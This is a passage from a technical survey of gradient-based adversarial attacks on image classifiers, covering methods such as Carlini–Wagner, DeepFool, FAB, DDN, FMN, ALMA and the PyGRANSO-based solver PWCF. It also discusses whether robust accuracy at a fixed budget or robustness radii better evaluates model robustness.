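where oᵢ is the distance by which value i exceeds its limit. A value that is 0.02 over its limit gets a stronger push back than one that is 0.01 over. CGD begins with w at 0.1 and halves it whenever the image strays beyond a threshold, which gradually shrinks towards the true budget. At every iteration, the attack also rounds and clips a copy of the image and checks whether that copy fools the model, so any success it reports is a valid adversarial example.

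CGD found 0.3% to 1.3% more adversarial examples than Auto-PGD with the MD loss and took 11% to 19% less time. Most of the total improvement therefore comes from the new loss. Lin and colleagues also chose CGD's starting threshold separately for each defence, from 1.5ε to 8ε, which may explain some of its small lead. Auto-PGD needs no such tuning.

Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation*, keep the projection but vary the size of the ball. Their attack aims at several likely wrong classes in turn, with up to 150 steps for each. It halves the step size α every 30 steps, starting at ε/2. Within each block of 30, the limit changes as follows:

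| Steps in the block | Limit on the perturbation | Limit in the first block |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | ε + α | 1.5ε |
| 11–20 | ε | ε |
| 21 | ε − α | 0.5ε |
| 22–30 | ε | ε |

The larger ball lets the attack pass around obstacles, and the single step in the smaller ball moves the image off the surface so it can approach from a new direction. By the last block, α is ε/32 and the limit barely changes. The attack tests a copy clipped to the true budget at every step, as in CGD.

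The attack left a lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 models, using on average about a sixteenth as many gradient computations. On one CIFAR-10 model, it left an accuracy of 67.55%, compared with 67.73% for AutoAttack, and succeeded on 18 images that AutoAttack had missed. Pan and colleagues reran AutoAttack on those images with 100 different random seeds, and it failed on ten of them every time, so more random restarts would probably not have closed the gap.

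Relaxing the limit accounts for only part of this result. When Pan and colleagues removed the relaxation from their attack and changed nothing else, robust accuracy rose by 0.12 to 0.27 points on six models, which eliminated the attack's lead over AutoAttack on all six. Adding the relaxation to AutoAttack's APGD component lowered accuracy by only 0.03 and 0.05 points on two models. The savings in computation have other causes, such as stopping at the first success and restarting only on images already close to the decision boundary.

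## What changes when the attack seeks the smallest perturbation?

PGD relies on a projection onto the norm ball, which is easy to compute. In the min-radius form, the constraint is that the image must fool the model, and the set of images that do so has no simple shape. Its edge is the network's decision boundary, so projecting onto it would require finding the nearest point on that boundary, which is the problem the attack must solve. For this reason, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) consider it harder to find the closest adversarial example than the worst image in a fixed region (*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*).

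Some attacks avoid this projection by adding the misclassification requirement to the objective as a penalty. Others approximate the decision boundary by a flat surface, whose nearest point can be computed with a formula. Others guess a radius and correct it after every step.

### Turning the constraint into a penalty

The L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues looks for a small perturbation r that produces a chosen label l by solving

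$$\min_{r} \; c\,|r| + \mathrm{loss}(x+r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+r \in [0,1]^n$$

The constant c controls how heavily the objective penalizes large perturbations. If c is too high, the image barely changes and the attack fails, while if it is too low, the attack succeeds with a larger change than it needs. The attacker therefore solves the problem for several values and keeps the highest c that still produces label l. The paper specifies the lowest c, apparently by mistake, since c multiplies the size term. The solver, L-BFGS, estimates the curvature of the objective from recent gradients, and the version used here also keeps every pixel within its limits.

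This procedure would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex, but neural networks are not convex, so it finds only an approximation. The resulting perturbations still fooled three nonlinear MNIST digit networks on every training image, with an average root-mean-square change of 0.058 to 0.086 per pixel. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused errors on at most 0.8% of images.

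Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, put the constant on the other term and replaced the training loss with a gap between logits. For a target class t, their ℓ2 attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

If κ is zero, the penalty disappears as soon as the target class has the highest logit, and the attack then only shrinks the perturbation. A positive κ requires the target logit to exceed all others by at least κ, which makes the mistake more confident but the perturbation larger. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks as two ways to handle this trade-off between confidence and size.

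To see the effect of c, suppose an image has one pixel, and the target class trails by 1 − 2δ when that pixel rises by δ. The smallest successful change is then 0.5, and the objective is δ² + c·max(1 − 2δ, 0). For any c below 0.5, the minimum is at δ = c, and the attack fails. For any c of 0.5 or more, the minimum is at exactly 0.5, so a perfect solver could use a very large c. But gradient descent starting at δ = 0 with c = 50 and a step size of 0.01 jumps to δ = 1 in its first step, twice as far as necessary. Later steps would move a single pixel back toward 0.5, but with thousands of pixels, a large first step may lead the attack across the boundary far from the nearest point.

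Carlini and Wagner saw this pattern on MNIST. With c below 0.1 their attack rarely succeeded, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but found larger perturbations. The smallest successful c gave a perturbation within 5% of the best found with any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. They therefore use a binary search that raises c after a failure and lowers it after a success. Their main experiment tried 20 values of c with 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 steps per attack. No single value would have given the smallest perturbation for every image. When Rony and colleagues ran the attack on MNIST, the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000.

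The computation made the attack much stronger. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of the first, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found adversarial examples for every image they tried on distilled networks.

The smallest successful perturbation leaves the image right at the decision boundary, where even rounding can undo the attack. Real images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so Carlini and Wagner round their result and, if the attack then fails, adjust one value at a time until it succeeds again.

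### Seven objectives and three ways to handle the box

Carlini and Wagner chose the logit gap by experiment. They combined seven objectives with three ways of keeping pixel values between 0 and 1:

- **Clipping after each step.** This can interfere with optimisers that use momentum, because it moves the image without updating the stored average of past gradients.
- **Clipping inside the objective.** The network receives a clipped copy of the image. If a pixel goes well past its limit, small changes to it have no effect, so its derivative is zero and it can get stuck.
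- **Changing variables.** The attack optimises a new variable w and sets each pixel to (tanh(w) + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1 for every w.

They tested each combination on 1,000 random MNIST cases. For random target classes, the table gives the success rate and the average ℓ2 size of the perturbation in successful attacks.

| Objective to minimise | Change of variables | Clipping inside the objective | Clipping after each step |
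|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 (100%) | 5.21 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) |
| Gap between probabilities | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| Smoothed gap between probabilities | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| Shortfall of the target's probability from 0.5 | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| Gap between logits | 3.47 (100%) | 4.11 (100%) | 3.41 (100%) |
| Smoothed gap between logits | 3.53 (100%) | 4.14 (100%) | 3.43 (100%) |

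The table omits one objective that did about as well as the logit gaps. Its printed formula takes the logarithm of 2p − 2, where p is a probability. Because 2p − 2 is never positive, the logarithm is undefined, and it is unclear what the experiment computed.

Carlini and Wagner report that the best and worst objectives differ by about a factor of three. They call cross-entropy the worst, but their own figures do not support this. Cross-entropy succeeded every time, with perturbations 21% to 27% larger than those from the logit gap, while the three objectives based on probabilities failed on 26% to 56% of attempts. The low averages for these three in the first column are misleading because they exclude the failures, which were probably the harder cases.

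How the attack enforces the box constraint matters less. Carlini and Wagner used a change of variables for their ℓ2 attack, although clipping after each step gave slightly smaller perturbations when the objective was the logit gap. Clipping inside the objective made them about 20% larger.

They attribute the differences between objectives to using a single value of c to balance perturbation size against misclassification for the whole run. On the straight path from an image to its adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost linearly, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at the start. A c large enough to get the attack moving there is far too large once the curve steepens. For the objective based on a probability of 0.5, the average c was about a million. The logit gap has no flat stretch, so the same c can work throughout.

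This account is convincing for the objectives based on probabilities but less so for cross-entropy. Carlini and Wagner report that its gradient averaged 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. But when cross-entropy measures the loss for the target class, the weights in its gradient sum to 1 − p_t, which is close to 1 when the target is unlikely. The gradient should therefore be substantial at the start. Their printed formula also has the wrong sign for a targeted attack, so they may have tested a different version from the one they printed.

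### The distance to a linear boundary

If the boundary were flat, the attacker could calculate the smallest perturbation directly. Let g = z_k − z_y be the lead of a wrong class k over the correct class y, which is negative while the model is right, and let w be the gradient of g. A perturbation δ reaches the boundary when w·δ = |g|. By Hölder's inequality, with ℓq again the dual norm of ℓp, its size must be at least

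$$d_p = \frac{|z_k - z_y|}{\|\nabla (z_k - z_y)\|_q}$$

and the best step for each norm, as derived for PGD, reaches the boundary with exactly that size. For example, if the wrong class trails by 0.2 and the gradient is (3, −4), the distance is 0.2/5 = 0.04 in the ℓ2 norm, 0.2/7 ≈ 0.029 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.2/4 = 0.05 in the ℓ1 norm. The ℓ2 step is (0.024, −0.032).

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) turns this formula into an attack. It computes the distance for every wrong class, steps to the nearest boundary, and repeats from the new image until the label changes. The nearest boundary may not belong to the runner-up. A class that trails by 0.3 with a gradient norm of 10 is at a distance of 0.03, while one that trails by 0.2 with a gradient norm of 5 is farther away, at 0.04. The final perturbation often ends exactly on the boundary, so the attack enlarges it by 2%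 to cross it. With two classes, DeepFool amounts to Newton's method for finding where a function is zero.

DeepFool has no step size or penalty constant to tune. On four networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, its perturbations were 4% to 23% smaller on average than those from the L-BFGS attack, and it ran more than 30 times faster. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not find the smallest perturbation, because each step takes the shortest route from the current image, not the original.

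*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduces FAB, an attack that shrinks useless changes that DeepFool would keep. Suppose the original image has two pixels, the attack has so far changed them by (0.08, 0.06), and the estimated boundary lies where the first pixel has risen by 0.10. DeepFool would move to (0.10, 0.06), keeping the useless change to the second pixel. The boundary point nearest the original image is (0.10, 0). FAB takes a weighted average of these two points. With a weight of 0.1 on the point nearest the original, it moves to (0.10, 0.054), which begins to reduce the change to the second pixel.

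The weight depends on how far the current image and the original are from the estimated boundary. Here those distances are 0.02 and 0.10, so the weight would be 0.02/0.12, or about 0.17, but this example caps it at 0.1. The weight is small when the current image is close to the boundary, because the linear approximation is accurate only near that image.

A full iteration of FAB has these steps:

1. Find the wrong class with the nearest estimated boundary.
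2. Project the current image and the original onto that boundary, within the box. FAB solves this exactly, while DeepFool projects first and clips afterwards.
3. Move to the weighted average, usually going slightly past the boundary.
4. If the new image fools the model, save it if it is the closest so far, then move 10% of the way back to the original and continue from there.

After the last iteration, FAB searches the line between its best adversarial example and the original. If the wrong class leads by 0.05 at the adversarial example and trails by 0.20 at the original, a straight-line estimate puts the boundary one fifth of the way back to the original. FAB checks the estimate and refines it twice more.

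In a test on an adversarially trained MNIST network, averaging the two projections made FAB stronger than DeepFool, even without the backward move. FAB with the backward move but no averaging was weaker than the full attack.

FAB also does not depend on the scale of the logits, because rescaling them multiplies the lead and its gradient by the same factor, which leaves the distance unchanged. Logits large enough to stop PGD on cross-entropy therefore do not stop FAB on their own. However, finding the nearest class requires a gradient for every wrong class, which takes a lot of computation with 1,000 classes.

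### Changing the radius at every step

Liang and colleagues describe another way to rewrite the problem. It introduces a separate variable for the radius:

$$\min_{x',\,t} \; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{i \neq y} f_i(x') \ge f_y(x'), \quad d(x,x') \le t, \quad x' \in [0,1]^n$$

The attack can then use gradients to choose the direction of the perturbation and a simple rule to choose its size. Rony and colleagues do this for the ℓ2 norm in their decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN):

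```
δ ← 0, ε ← 1
repeat K times:
    g ← gradient of the cross-entropy at x + δ, scaled to length α
    if x + δ fools the model:  ε ← (1 − γ) ε
    otherwise:                 ε ← (1 + γ) ε
    δ ← δ + g
    δ ← ε · δ / ‖δ‖₂
    clip x + δ to [0, 1]
return the smallest δ that fooled the model
```

Unlike PGD, DDN rescales the perturbation to length ε even when it is shorter, so a failure always moves the image outward before clipping. Successes and failures tend to alternate near the boundary, and each success-failure pair multiplies the radius by (1 − γ)(1 + γ) = 1 − γ², or 0.9975 if γ is 0.05, so the search becomes finer near the boundary.

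DDN matched the Carlini–Wagner attack with about a hundredth of the iterations. On 1,000 ImageNet images, untargeted DDN took less than ten minutes and gave better results than the Carlini–Wagner attack, which took more than 35 hours. DDN is fast enough to use a minimum-norm attack in adversarial training, unlike the earlier L-BFGS attack.

Two features could slow or weaken DDN. The radius always starts at 1, and with γ = 0.05 it takes 45 successes in a row to bring it down to 0.1. DDN also uses cross-entropy, whose gradient can round to zero. Scaling the gradient to a fixed length helps when it is small, but not when it is zero.

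The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), by Pintor and colleagues, addresses both problems and works with ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. It replaces cross-entropy with the gap between logits and, until it first succeeds, sets the radius with the linear distance formula. Each iteration works as follows:

1. If the attack has never succeeded, set the radius to the current perturbation's size plus the estimated distance to the boundary. With a perturbation of 0.10, a logit gap of 0.2 and a gradient norm of 5, the new radius is 0.14.
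2. If the current image fools the model, shrink the radius by a factor of 1 − γ, or to the size of the best perturbation so far if that is smaller.
3. If the current image fails but an earlier one succeeded, enlarge the radius by a factor of 1 + γ.
4. Take a gradient step, project onto the ball with the new radius and clip to the box.

Both γ and the step size shrink over the run, so the radius makes large moves early and small ones late.

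### Searching over budgets with a fixed-budget attack

An evaluator can also estimate a radius with an ordinary fixed-budget attack by running it at several values of ε. Suppose an image's ℓ∞ radius is between 0 and 0.064. The evaluator first runs the attack at 0.032. If it succeeds, the next budget is 0.016, and if that fails, the next is 0.024. Each run halves the interval, so six runs narrow it to 0.001. With a 100-step attack, that takes 600 gradient steps per image. If a run at 0.032 returns an adversarial example at 0.027, the evaluator can use 0.027 as the new upper limit.

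The upper end of the binary search interval is always reliable because it comes from a real adversarial example, but the lower end can be wrong because the attack may miss one that exists. If the attack misses an adversarial example at 0.016, the search will never go below 0.016, even if the true radius is 0.010. More restarts at each budget reduce this risk but multiply the computation.

DDN and FMN can be seen as the same search with one gradient step per budget. Unlike binary search, they can reverse a mistaken decision at the next step. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to Auto-PGD. Their version, APGD_min, takes its first radius from the linear distance formula. Like FMN, it then shrinks the radius towards the size of the best perturbation after a success and expands it after a failure. The step size changes in proportion to the radius.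 At its checkpoints, APGD_min halves the step size and returns to the closest adversarial example found so far, whereas Auto-PGD returns to the image with the highest loss.

### Changing the penalty at every step

The Carlini–Wagner attack starts a new run for each value of its penalty constant. Primal-dual methods adjust the constant during a single run. They use a function called the Lagrangian,

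$$\|\delta\|_p + \lambda\, h(x+\delta), \qquad h = z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i$$

where h is positive while the model is right. At each iteration, the attack changes δ to lower this function, then raises the multiplier λ if h is positive and lowers it if h is negative, without letting it fall below zero. Repeated failures therefore make misclassification count for more, and repeated successes make size count for more.

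Primal-dual proximal gradient descent (PDPGD) combines this with a proximal step for the norm. An ordinary gradient step on the ℓ1 norm rarely leaves a pixel change at exactly zero, so PDPGD takes a gradient step only on the misclassification term and then applies the proximal step. For the ℓ1 norm, the proximal step shrinks each pixel change by the same amount, stopping at zero. Projection onto the ℓ1 ball does the same, but there the amount depends on a budget instead of the step size. With a reduction of 0.02, the perturbation (0.05, −0.01) becomes (0.03, 0). Similar operations exist for the ℓ0, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, so PDPGD works with all four.

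ALMA is based on the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a squared penalty to the multiplier. In the textbook version, with a penalty weight of 1 and a multiplier μ, each round minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0,\; \mu + h)^2$$

and then replaces μ with max(0, μ + h). In the one-pixel example, h = 1 − 2δ and the correct answer is 0.5. The first three rounds go as follows:

| Round | μ at the start | Best δ | Remaining h | New μ |
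|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 0.444 |
| 3 | 0.444 | 0.481 | 0.037 | 0.481 |

The shortfall drops to a third of its previous value in every round, and μ approaches 0.5, the smallest penalty constant that worked in the Carlini–Wagner version, so no search over constants is necessary. ALMA saves computation by updating the multiplier after every gradient step instead of after a full minimisation. All the perturbations in the table still fall slightly short of the boundary, so a practical attack also has to make sure that it crosses. With a deep network, neither ALMA nor PDPGD can guarantee the smallest perturbation, because the attack can settle in a local minimum even with a good multiplier.

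### Counting changed pixels

The ℓ0 norm, which is not strictly a norm, counts how many values the attacker has changed, regardless of the size of each change. It suits an attacker who can change a few pixels by any amount. The count is constant almost everywhere and jumps when a change reaches zero, so its gradient can't be used to minimize it.

The number of changed pixels (the ℓ0 distance) is not differentiable, so Carlini and Wagner reduced it indirectly by running their ℓ2 attack repeatedly. After each run, they identified pixels that had little effect on the result and fixed them at their original values. The attack ends with a small set of pixels that can be changed to fool the model, but a different set might be smaller still.

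The σ-zero attack replaces the count with a smooth function:

$$\|\delta\|_0 \approx \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}$$

With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.5 as 0.996. The function is steep for small changes and nearly flat for large ones, so following its gradient removes small changes and barely affects large ones. A smaller σ brings the sum closer to the true count but makes it flat over more of its range.

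Gradient steps can bring a change close to zero without reaching it, so σ-zero also sets every change below a threshold to exactly zero. It raises the threshold when the image fools the model and lowers it otherwise, much as DDN adjusts its radius.

Papers measure the ℓ0 size of a perturbation differently. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once even if all three of its colour values change, while others count each changed colour value separately. A perturbation that changes all three colour values of 10 pixels therefore has an ℓ0 size of 10 by the first method and 30 by the second.

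### Robustness radius or robust accuracy?

Liang and colleagues argue that evaluators should report robustness radii instead of robust accuracy at one budget. In their view, nobody has properly justified the standard budgets. The usual rationale for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 on CIFAR-10 is that the change should not alter an image's true label, but other values would also meet that condition. They also cite earlier work showing that one model can be more robust than another at one budget and less robust at a different one. Liang, Liang and colleagues, in *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness*, call robust accuracy at a preset budget a bad metric. Each image has its own radius, so radii also show which images a model handles worst.

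The ranking of robust models can change with the perturbation budget. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten budgets on 30 robust models. Under the ℓ2 norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking as the budget changed. At the standard ℓ2 budget, a model by Wang and colleagues kept an accuracy of 71.1%, compared with 58.9% for a model by Maini and colleagues, but the order reversed at larger budgets.

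Such reversals are less common for the ℓ∞ norm, which most published comparisons use. All ten ImageNet models changed rank by at least two places, but Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair whose order reversed beyond the standard ℓ∞ budget. Some of these rank changes probably come from very small or very large budgets, where many models have similar accuracies.

Liang and colleagues also call the radius more reliable, since many different perturbations can solve the max-loss problem, while all solutions to the min-radius problem have the same size. This is true of exact solutions, but real attacks may return a perturbation that is too large, by an amount that depends on the solver. On 88 CIFAR-10 images, FAB found a median ℓ1 radius of 10.50, while Liang and colleagues' own solver found 7.29.

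Robust accuracy is in one respect less sensitive to such errors, because an overestimated radius changes it only if the true radius is within the budget and the estimate is outside it. In the invented example of ten images near the start, the attack overestimated seven radii, yet the robust accuracy at a budget of 0.05 was correct. The mean estimated radius was 0.0338, about 15% above the true mean of 0.0293.

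Averaging radii also removes much of the detail that makes them attractive. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of images whose radius is above ε, so the area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε equals the average radius. The Defense Optimality Index of Scionis and colleagues divides this area by that of an ideal model, which has the largest radius any tested model achieved on each image, so the index is the average radius rescaled. It avoids choosing one budget, but still involves a choice to give equal weight to equal intervals of ε.

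That choice can hide large differences. If model A has a radius of 0.03 on every image, and model B has a radius of 0 on half the images and 0.07 on the rest, B has the higher average. But at a budget of 0.02, A is right on every image and B on only half. Among real models, the Maini model scores slightly higher on the index than the Wang model under the ℓ2 norm, at 60.4% against 59.5%, although it was 12 points behind at the standard budget. Scionis and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the curve as well as the area.

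The main argument for a fixed budget is that it states in advance what the attacker may do. Results for the same budget and test images can then be compared, and a defender who knows the attacker's limit can ignore larger perturbations. But the standard budgets are rarely based on knowledge of that limit. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) argue in *Adversarial Examples* that a machine cannot tell small perturbations from large ones, so both have the same impact on security. This weakens the claim that a budget of 0.03 represents a real threat, but it also weakens the case for measuring the smallest perturbation, since an attacker has no reason to look for it if nobody inspects the images.

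The standard budget is therefore better understood as a convention for comparing models than as a description of an attacker. An evaluator can keep that convention and still report the whole curve, since one set of radii gives the robust accuracy at every budget. The estimate at the standard budget need not be much less accurate. On 13 models that Scionis and colleagues had not used to design their combination of minimum-norm attacks, the combination gave robust accuracies at the standard ℓ∞ budgets that were on average only 0.2 points higher than AutoAttack's.

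## Can a general-purpose constrained solver do better?

PGD needs a projection onto the allowed set, and FAB needs a formula for the distance to a flat boundary. Both also run for a number of iterations that the evaluator fixes in advance. A general-purpose constrained solver avoids these requirements. It accepts any problem of the form

$$\min_x \; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_i(x) \le 0, \;\; h_j(x) = 0$$

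and both attack problems fit this template. In the max-loss form, g is the loss with its sign reversed, and the constraints are the budget and the box. In the min-radius form, g is the size of the perturbation, and misclassification becomes one of the constraints.

The solver sets its own step length through a line search, which tries several lengths along the chosen direction and keeps one that makes enough progress. It stops when the total constraint violation is small enough and the point is close enough to meeting the first-order conditions for a local optimum (stationarity). If a run reaches its iteration limit without passing this test, the evaluator knows that the search is unfinished, whereas APGD and FAB don't provide this warning.

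### Why solvers for smooth problems struggle

Ipopt and Knitro, two established general solvers, assume a smooth objective and smooth constraints. Ipopt computes each step from first and second derivatives, so it needs functions that have both everywhere, as Parker, Dowson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Nonlinear Optimization with GPU-Accelerated Neural Network Constraints*. Many image classifiers are not smooth because they use the ReLU function, max(a, 0), which has a kink at zero. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances also have kinks. Between its kinks, a ReLU network is linear, so its second derivatives are zero and don't help locate the next kink. *Deep Learning for Two-Stage Robust Integer Optimization* (2023) nevertheless proposes Ipopt as a quick heuristic for ReLU networks, using only first derivatives.

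In *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates*, Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer (2021) ran Ipopt on an engine-design problem that included a ReLU network. After 3,000 iterations, it had not converged and was still jumping between similar objective values. When they replaced ReLU with swish, a smooth function of similar shape, Ipopt converged in 25 iterations.

They also used Ipopt to look for the smallest ℓ2 change that makes a network classify an MNIST digit as a zero, testing 100 digits on each of ten small ReLU networks. Every run started from an image that the network already classified as a zero. In 56 of the 1,000 runs, Ipopt found no valid image closer to the original digit than the starting image.

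These failures disappeared when Yang and colleagues rewrote each ReLU as a set of smooth conditions. The output y of a ReLU with input a is the only number that satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ a and y(y − a) = 0. But every ReLU then adds variables to the problem, and the average solving time rose from 0.3 seconds for a network with 20 hidden units to 57 seconds for one with 200. Networks for colour photographs have far more units.

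A network's size is less of an obstacle if the network is smooth. Parker and colleagues trained MNIST classifiers with smooth activation functions and used Ipopt to find small ℓ1 changes that produced a chosen wrong label with at least 60% confidence. With derivatives computed on a GPU, Ipopt solved the problem for a network with 274 million parameters in 28 iterations and three seconds. Most of that time was spent computing second derivatives, which form a 784 × 784 matrix for an MNIST image. For an ImageNet photograph of the usual size, which has about 150,000 colour values, the matrix would have more than 22 billion entries.

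### How PyGRANSO computes a step

Curtis, Mitchell and Overton (2017) designed GRANSO, a MATLAB solver for functions with kinks, in *A BFGS-SQP method for nonsmooth, nonconvex, constrained optimization*. It only requires the objective and constraints to be differentiable almost everywhere, a condition that ReLU networks and all the usual distances meet. Liang, Mitchell and Sun (2022) ported it to Python as PyGRANSO in *NCVX* and added automatic gradients and GPU support, so an attacker only has to write code for the loss and the constraints.

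PyGRANSO combines the objective and the constraints in a penalty function,

$$\phi(x) = \mu \, g(x) + v(x)$$

where v is the sum of all constraint violations and μ sets the weight of the objective. Each iteration has the following steps:

1. Compute the gradients of the objective and the constraints at the current point, and use them to build a linear approximation of each.
2. Add an estimate of the curvature and solve the resulting quadratic problem, whose solution is the search direction.
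3. Check how much of the violation this direction should remove. If it is too little, lower μ and solve again.
4. Run a line search along the direction. It accepts a step if φ has fallen enough and the slope has flattened enough.
5. Stop if the stationarity measure and the violation are both below their tolerances.
6. Update the curvature estimate from the change in the gradients.

Solving a series of quadratic problems in this way is called sequential quadratic programming. The method is quasi-Newton because it estimates curvature from successive gradients. It does so with the BFGS update, which L-BFGS approximates using less memory.

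The third step replaces the search over penalty constants in the Carlini–Wagner attack. In the earlier one-pixel example, the attack minimises δ² subject to 1 − 2δ ≤ 0, and the solution is δ = 0.5. Suppose μ is 4 and the attack has reached δ = 0.25. The weighted objective rises and the violation falls, both with a slope of 2, so they cancel and the quadratic problem gives a step of zero, although the image does not yet fool the model. Halving μ reduces the weighted objective's slope to 1, so the two no longer cancel. With a curvature estimate of 1, the new step leads exactly to δ = 0.5.

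The stopping test also has to allow for kinks. At the minimum of a smooth function the gradient is zero, but the gradient of |x| is −1 on one side of its minimum and +1 on the other, however close the solver gets. PyGRANSO therefore keeps the gradients from several recent points and finds their shortest weighted average. For |x|, equal weights on −1 and +1 give zero, so the solver can stop.

Curtis and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no convergence guarantee, but report that it performs very well on difficult test problems in controller design.

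### Rewriting the attack for the solver

Liang and colleagues found that PyGRANSO was slow and often inaccurate when they applied it directly to attacks. They changed how they posed the problem and called the result PyGRANSO with constraint-folding (PWCF).

**Folding the constraints.** A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, each with a lower and an upper limit, so the box alone imposes 6,144 constraints. An ℓ∞ budget, written pixel by pixel, imposes another 6,144. The quadratic problem becomes harder to solve with every one of them. Folding replaces a whole group with a single constraint on the ℓ2 norm of the violations:

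$$\big\| \big(\max(c_1, 0), \, \ldots, \, \max(c_m, 0)\big) \big\|_2 \le 0$$

For pixel values of 1.03, 0.50 and −0.04, the box violations are 0.03, 0 and 0.04, and the folded value is 0.05. The folded value is zero only when every pixel is within its limits. Folding creates a new kink at the edge of the allowed set, which would be a problem for Ipopt but not for PyGRANSO.

**Replacing the ℓ∞ norm with per-pixel constraints.** The ℓ∞ norm depends only on the largest pixel change, so its gradient is zero for every other pixel. Suppose the limit is 0.03 and an attack has changed three pixels by 0.05, 0.04 and 0.02. The gradient of the norm is (1, 0, 0), which doesn't reduce the second pixel's change, even though it is also over the limit. If each pixel has its own constraint and the solver folds these into a single constraint, the gradient is about (0.89, 0.45, 0), which corrects both pixels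 at once.

In *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics*, an earlier account of the method, Liang, Liang and colleagues (2022) ran three versions on one CIFAR-10 image. The solver did not finish within ten minutes with the original ℓ∞ constraint or with separate pixel constraints but no folding. It did finish with separate pixel constraints and folding together.

For min-radius attacks, Liang and colleagues move the distance from the objective into the constraints. With the ℓ∞ norm, they minimise a radius variable t, subject to one constraint per pixel. With the ℓ1 norm, they give each pixel its own limit and minimise the sum of the limits. The ℓ1 version found a smaller radius than minimising the norm directly on 17 of 18 CIFAR-10 images.

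**Rescaling the objective.** Liang and colleagues multiply the objective by √n, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10, to keep the folded constraints from outweighing it. A typical ℓ∞ radius is around 0.03, while a folded constraint adds up violations from thousands of values. If all 3,072 changes exceed t by 0.01, the folded violation is 0.55. Without rescaling, the solver then works almost entirely on the constraints, and the imbalance is permanent because the solver can lower μ but never raise it. In their example without this factor, the line search failed at around the 25th iteration and left a much larger radius.

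**Clipping the loss.** In the max-loss form, the margin loss has no upper limit, so the solver can keep raising it by moving further outside the norm ball. Liang and colleagues clip it at 0.01, where the attack has already succeeded. Above that value the loss is flat, so only the constraints affect the next step. They clip cross-entropy at the logarithm of the number of classes, above which the model is always wrong. On one image with an ℓ2 budget, the solver found a valid adversarial example within a few iterations with clipping, but returned to the ball only slowly without it.

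PWCF restarts in two stages because full runs from many starting points would take too long. It first tries ten random starts for 20 to 200 iterations each, depending on the problem, and then continues only the best one. This is the start with the best objective among those that satisfy the constraints or, if none do, the one with the smallest violation. Liang and colleagues do not report how PWCF performs without the first stage.

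Most of the evidence for these changes comes from runs on single images, so the size of each benefit is uncertain. The changes also weaken the 2022 paper's claim that the method needs little or no tuning. The solver's settings may need little adjustment, but Liang and colleagues had to adapt the loss, the constraints and the scaling to the attack, and the right choices differ between norms.

### Do APGD and FAB stop too early?

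By default, AutoAttack limits each run of APGD and FAB to 100 iterations. To see whether this is enough, Liang and colleagues raised the limit to 500 on 88 CIFAR-10 images and to 1,000 on 85 images from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The iteration at which each attack reached its best objective value varied widely between images. It often came after the default limit, and sometimes close to the extended one. They conclude that the default limit mostly stops the attacks too early.

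This is convincing for FAB, which takes the same kind of step whatever its iteration limit, but the test exaggerates the problem for APGD, which spreads its checkpoints over the whole run. With a limit of 500, APGD cannot halve its step size before iteration 110, and a run with a limit of 100 would have made most of its reductions by then. If a 500-step run finds its best loss at iteration 400, a 100-step run might still have found it.

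Once an image fools the model, say at iteration 30, increasing the loss further also does not affect robust accuracy. For a min-radius attack like FAB, every late improvement reduces the reported radius, so stopping early affects the results more.

PWCF can stop at a different point for each image. Liang and colleagues set the tolerances for constraint violation and stationarity at 0.01 and allowed up to 400 iterations for the max-loss form and 4,000 for the min-radius form. Some runs still reached these limits, but the evaluator can then check both measures before deciding whether to continue. In one example for each form, the objective improved only marginally after both measures reached 0.01.

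A violation of 0.01 can matter. With a folded ℓ∞ constraint, one pixel could have changed by 0.04 when the budget is 0.03. If the excess were spread equally over all 3,072 values, each would be over the limit by less than 0.0002. A careful evaluator would clip the final image to the exact budget and run it through the model again.

Even a perfect stationarity score shows at most that a point is a local optimum. An appendix by Liang and colleagues contains an example, though they use it to make a different point. A one-unit ReLU network has the loss max(x′, 0)², and the attacker can choose any x′ between −1 and 1. The loss is highest at x′ = 1, but its slope is zero at x′ = 0, so that point is stationary even though its loss is the lowest possible.

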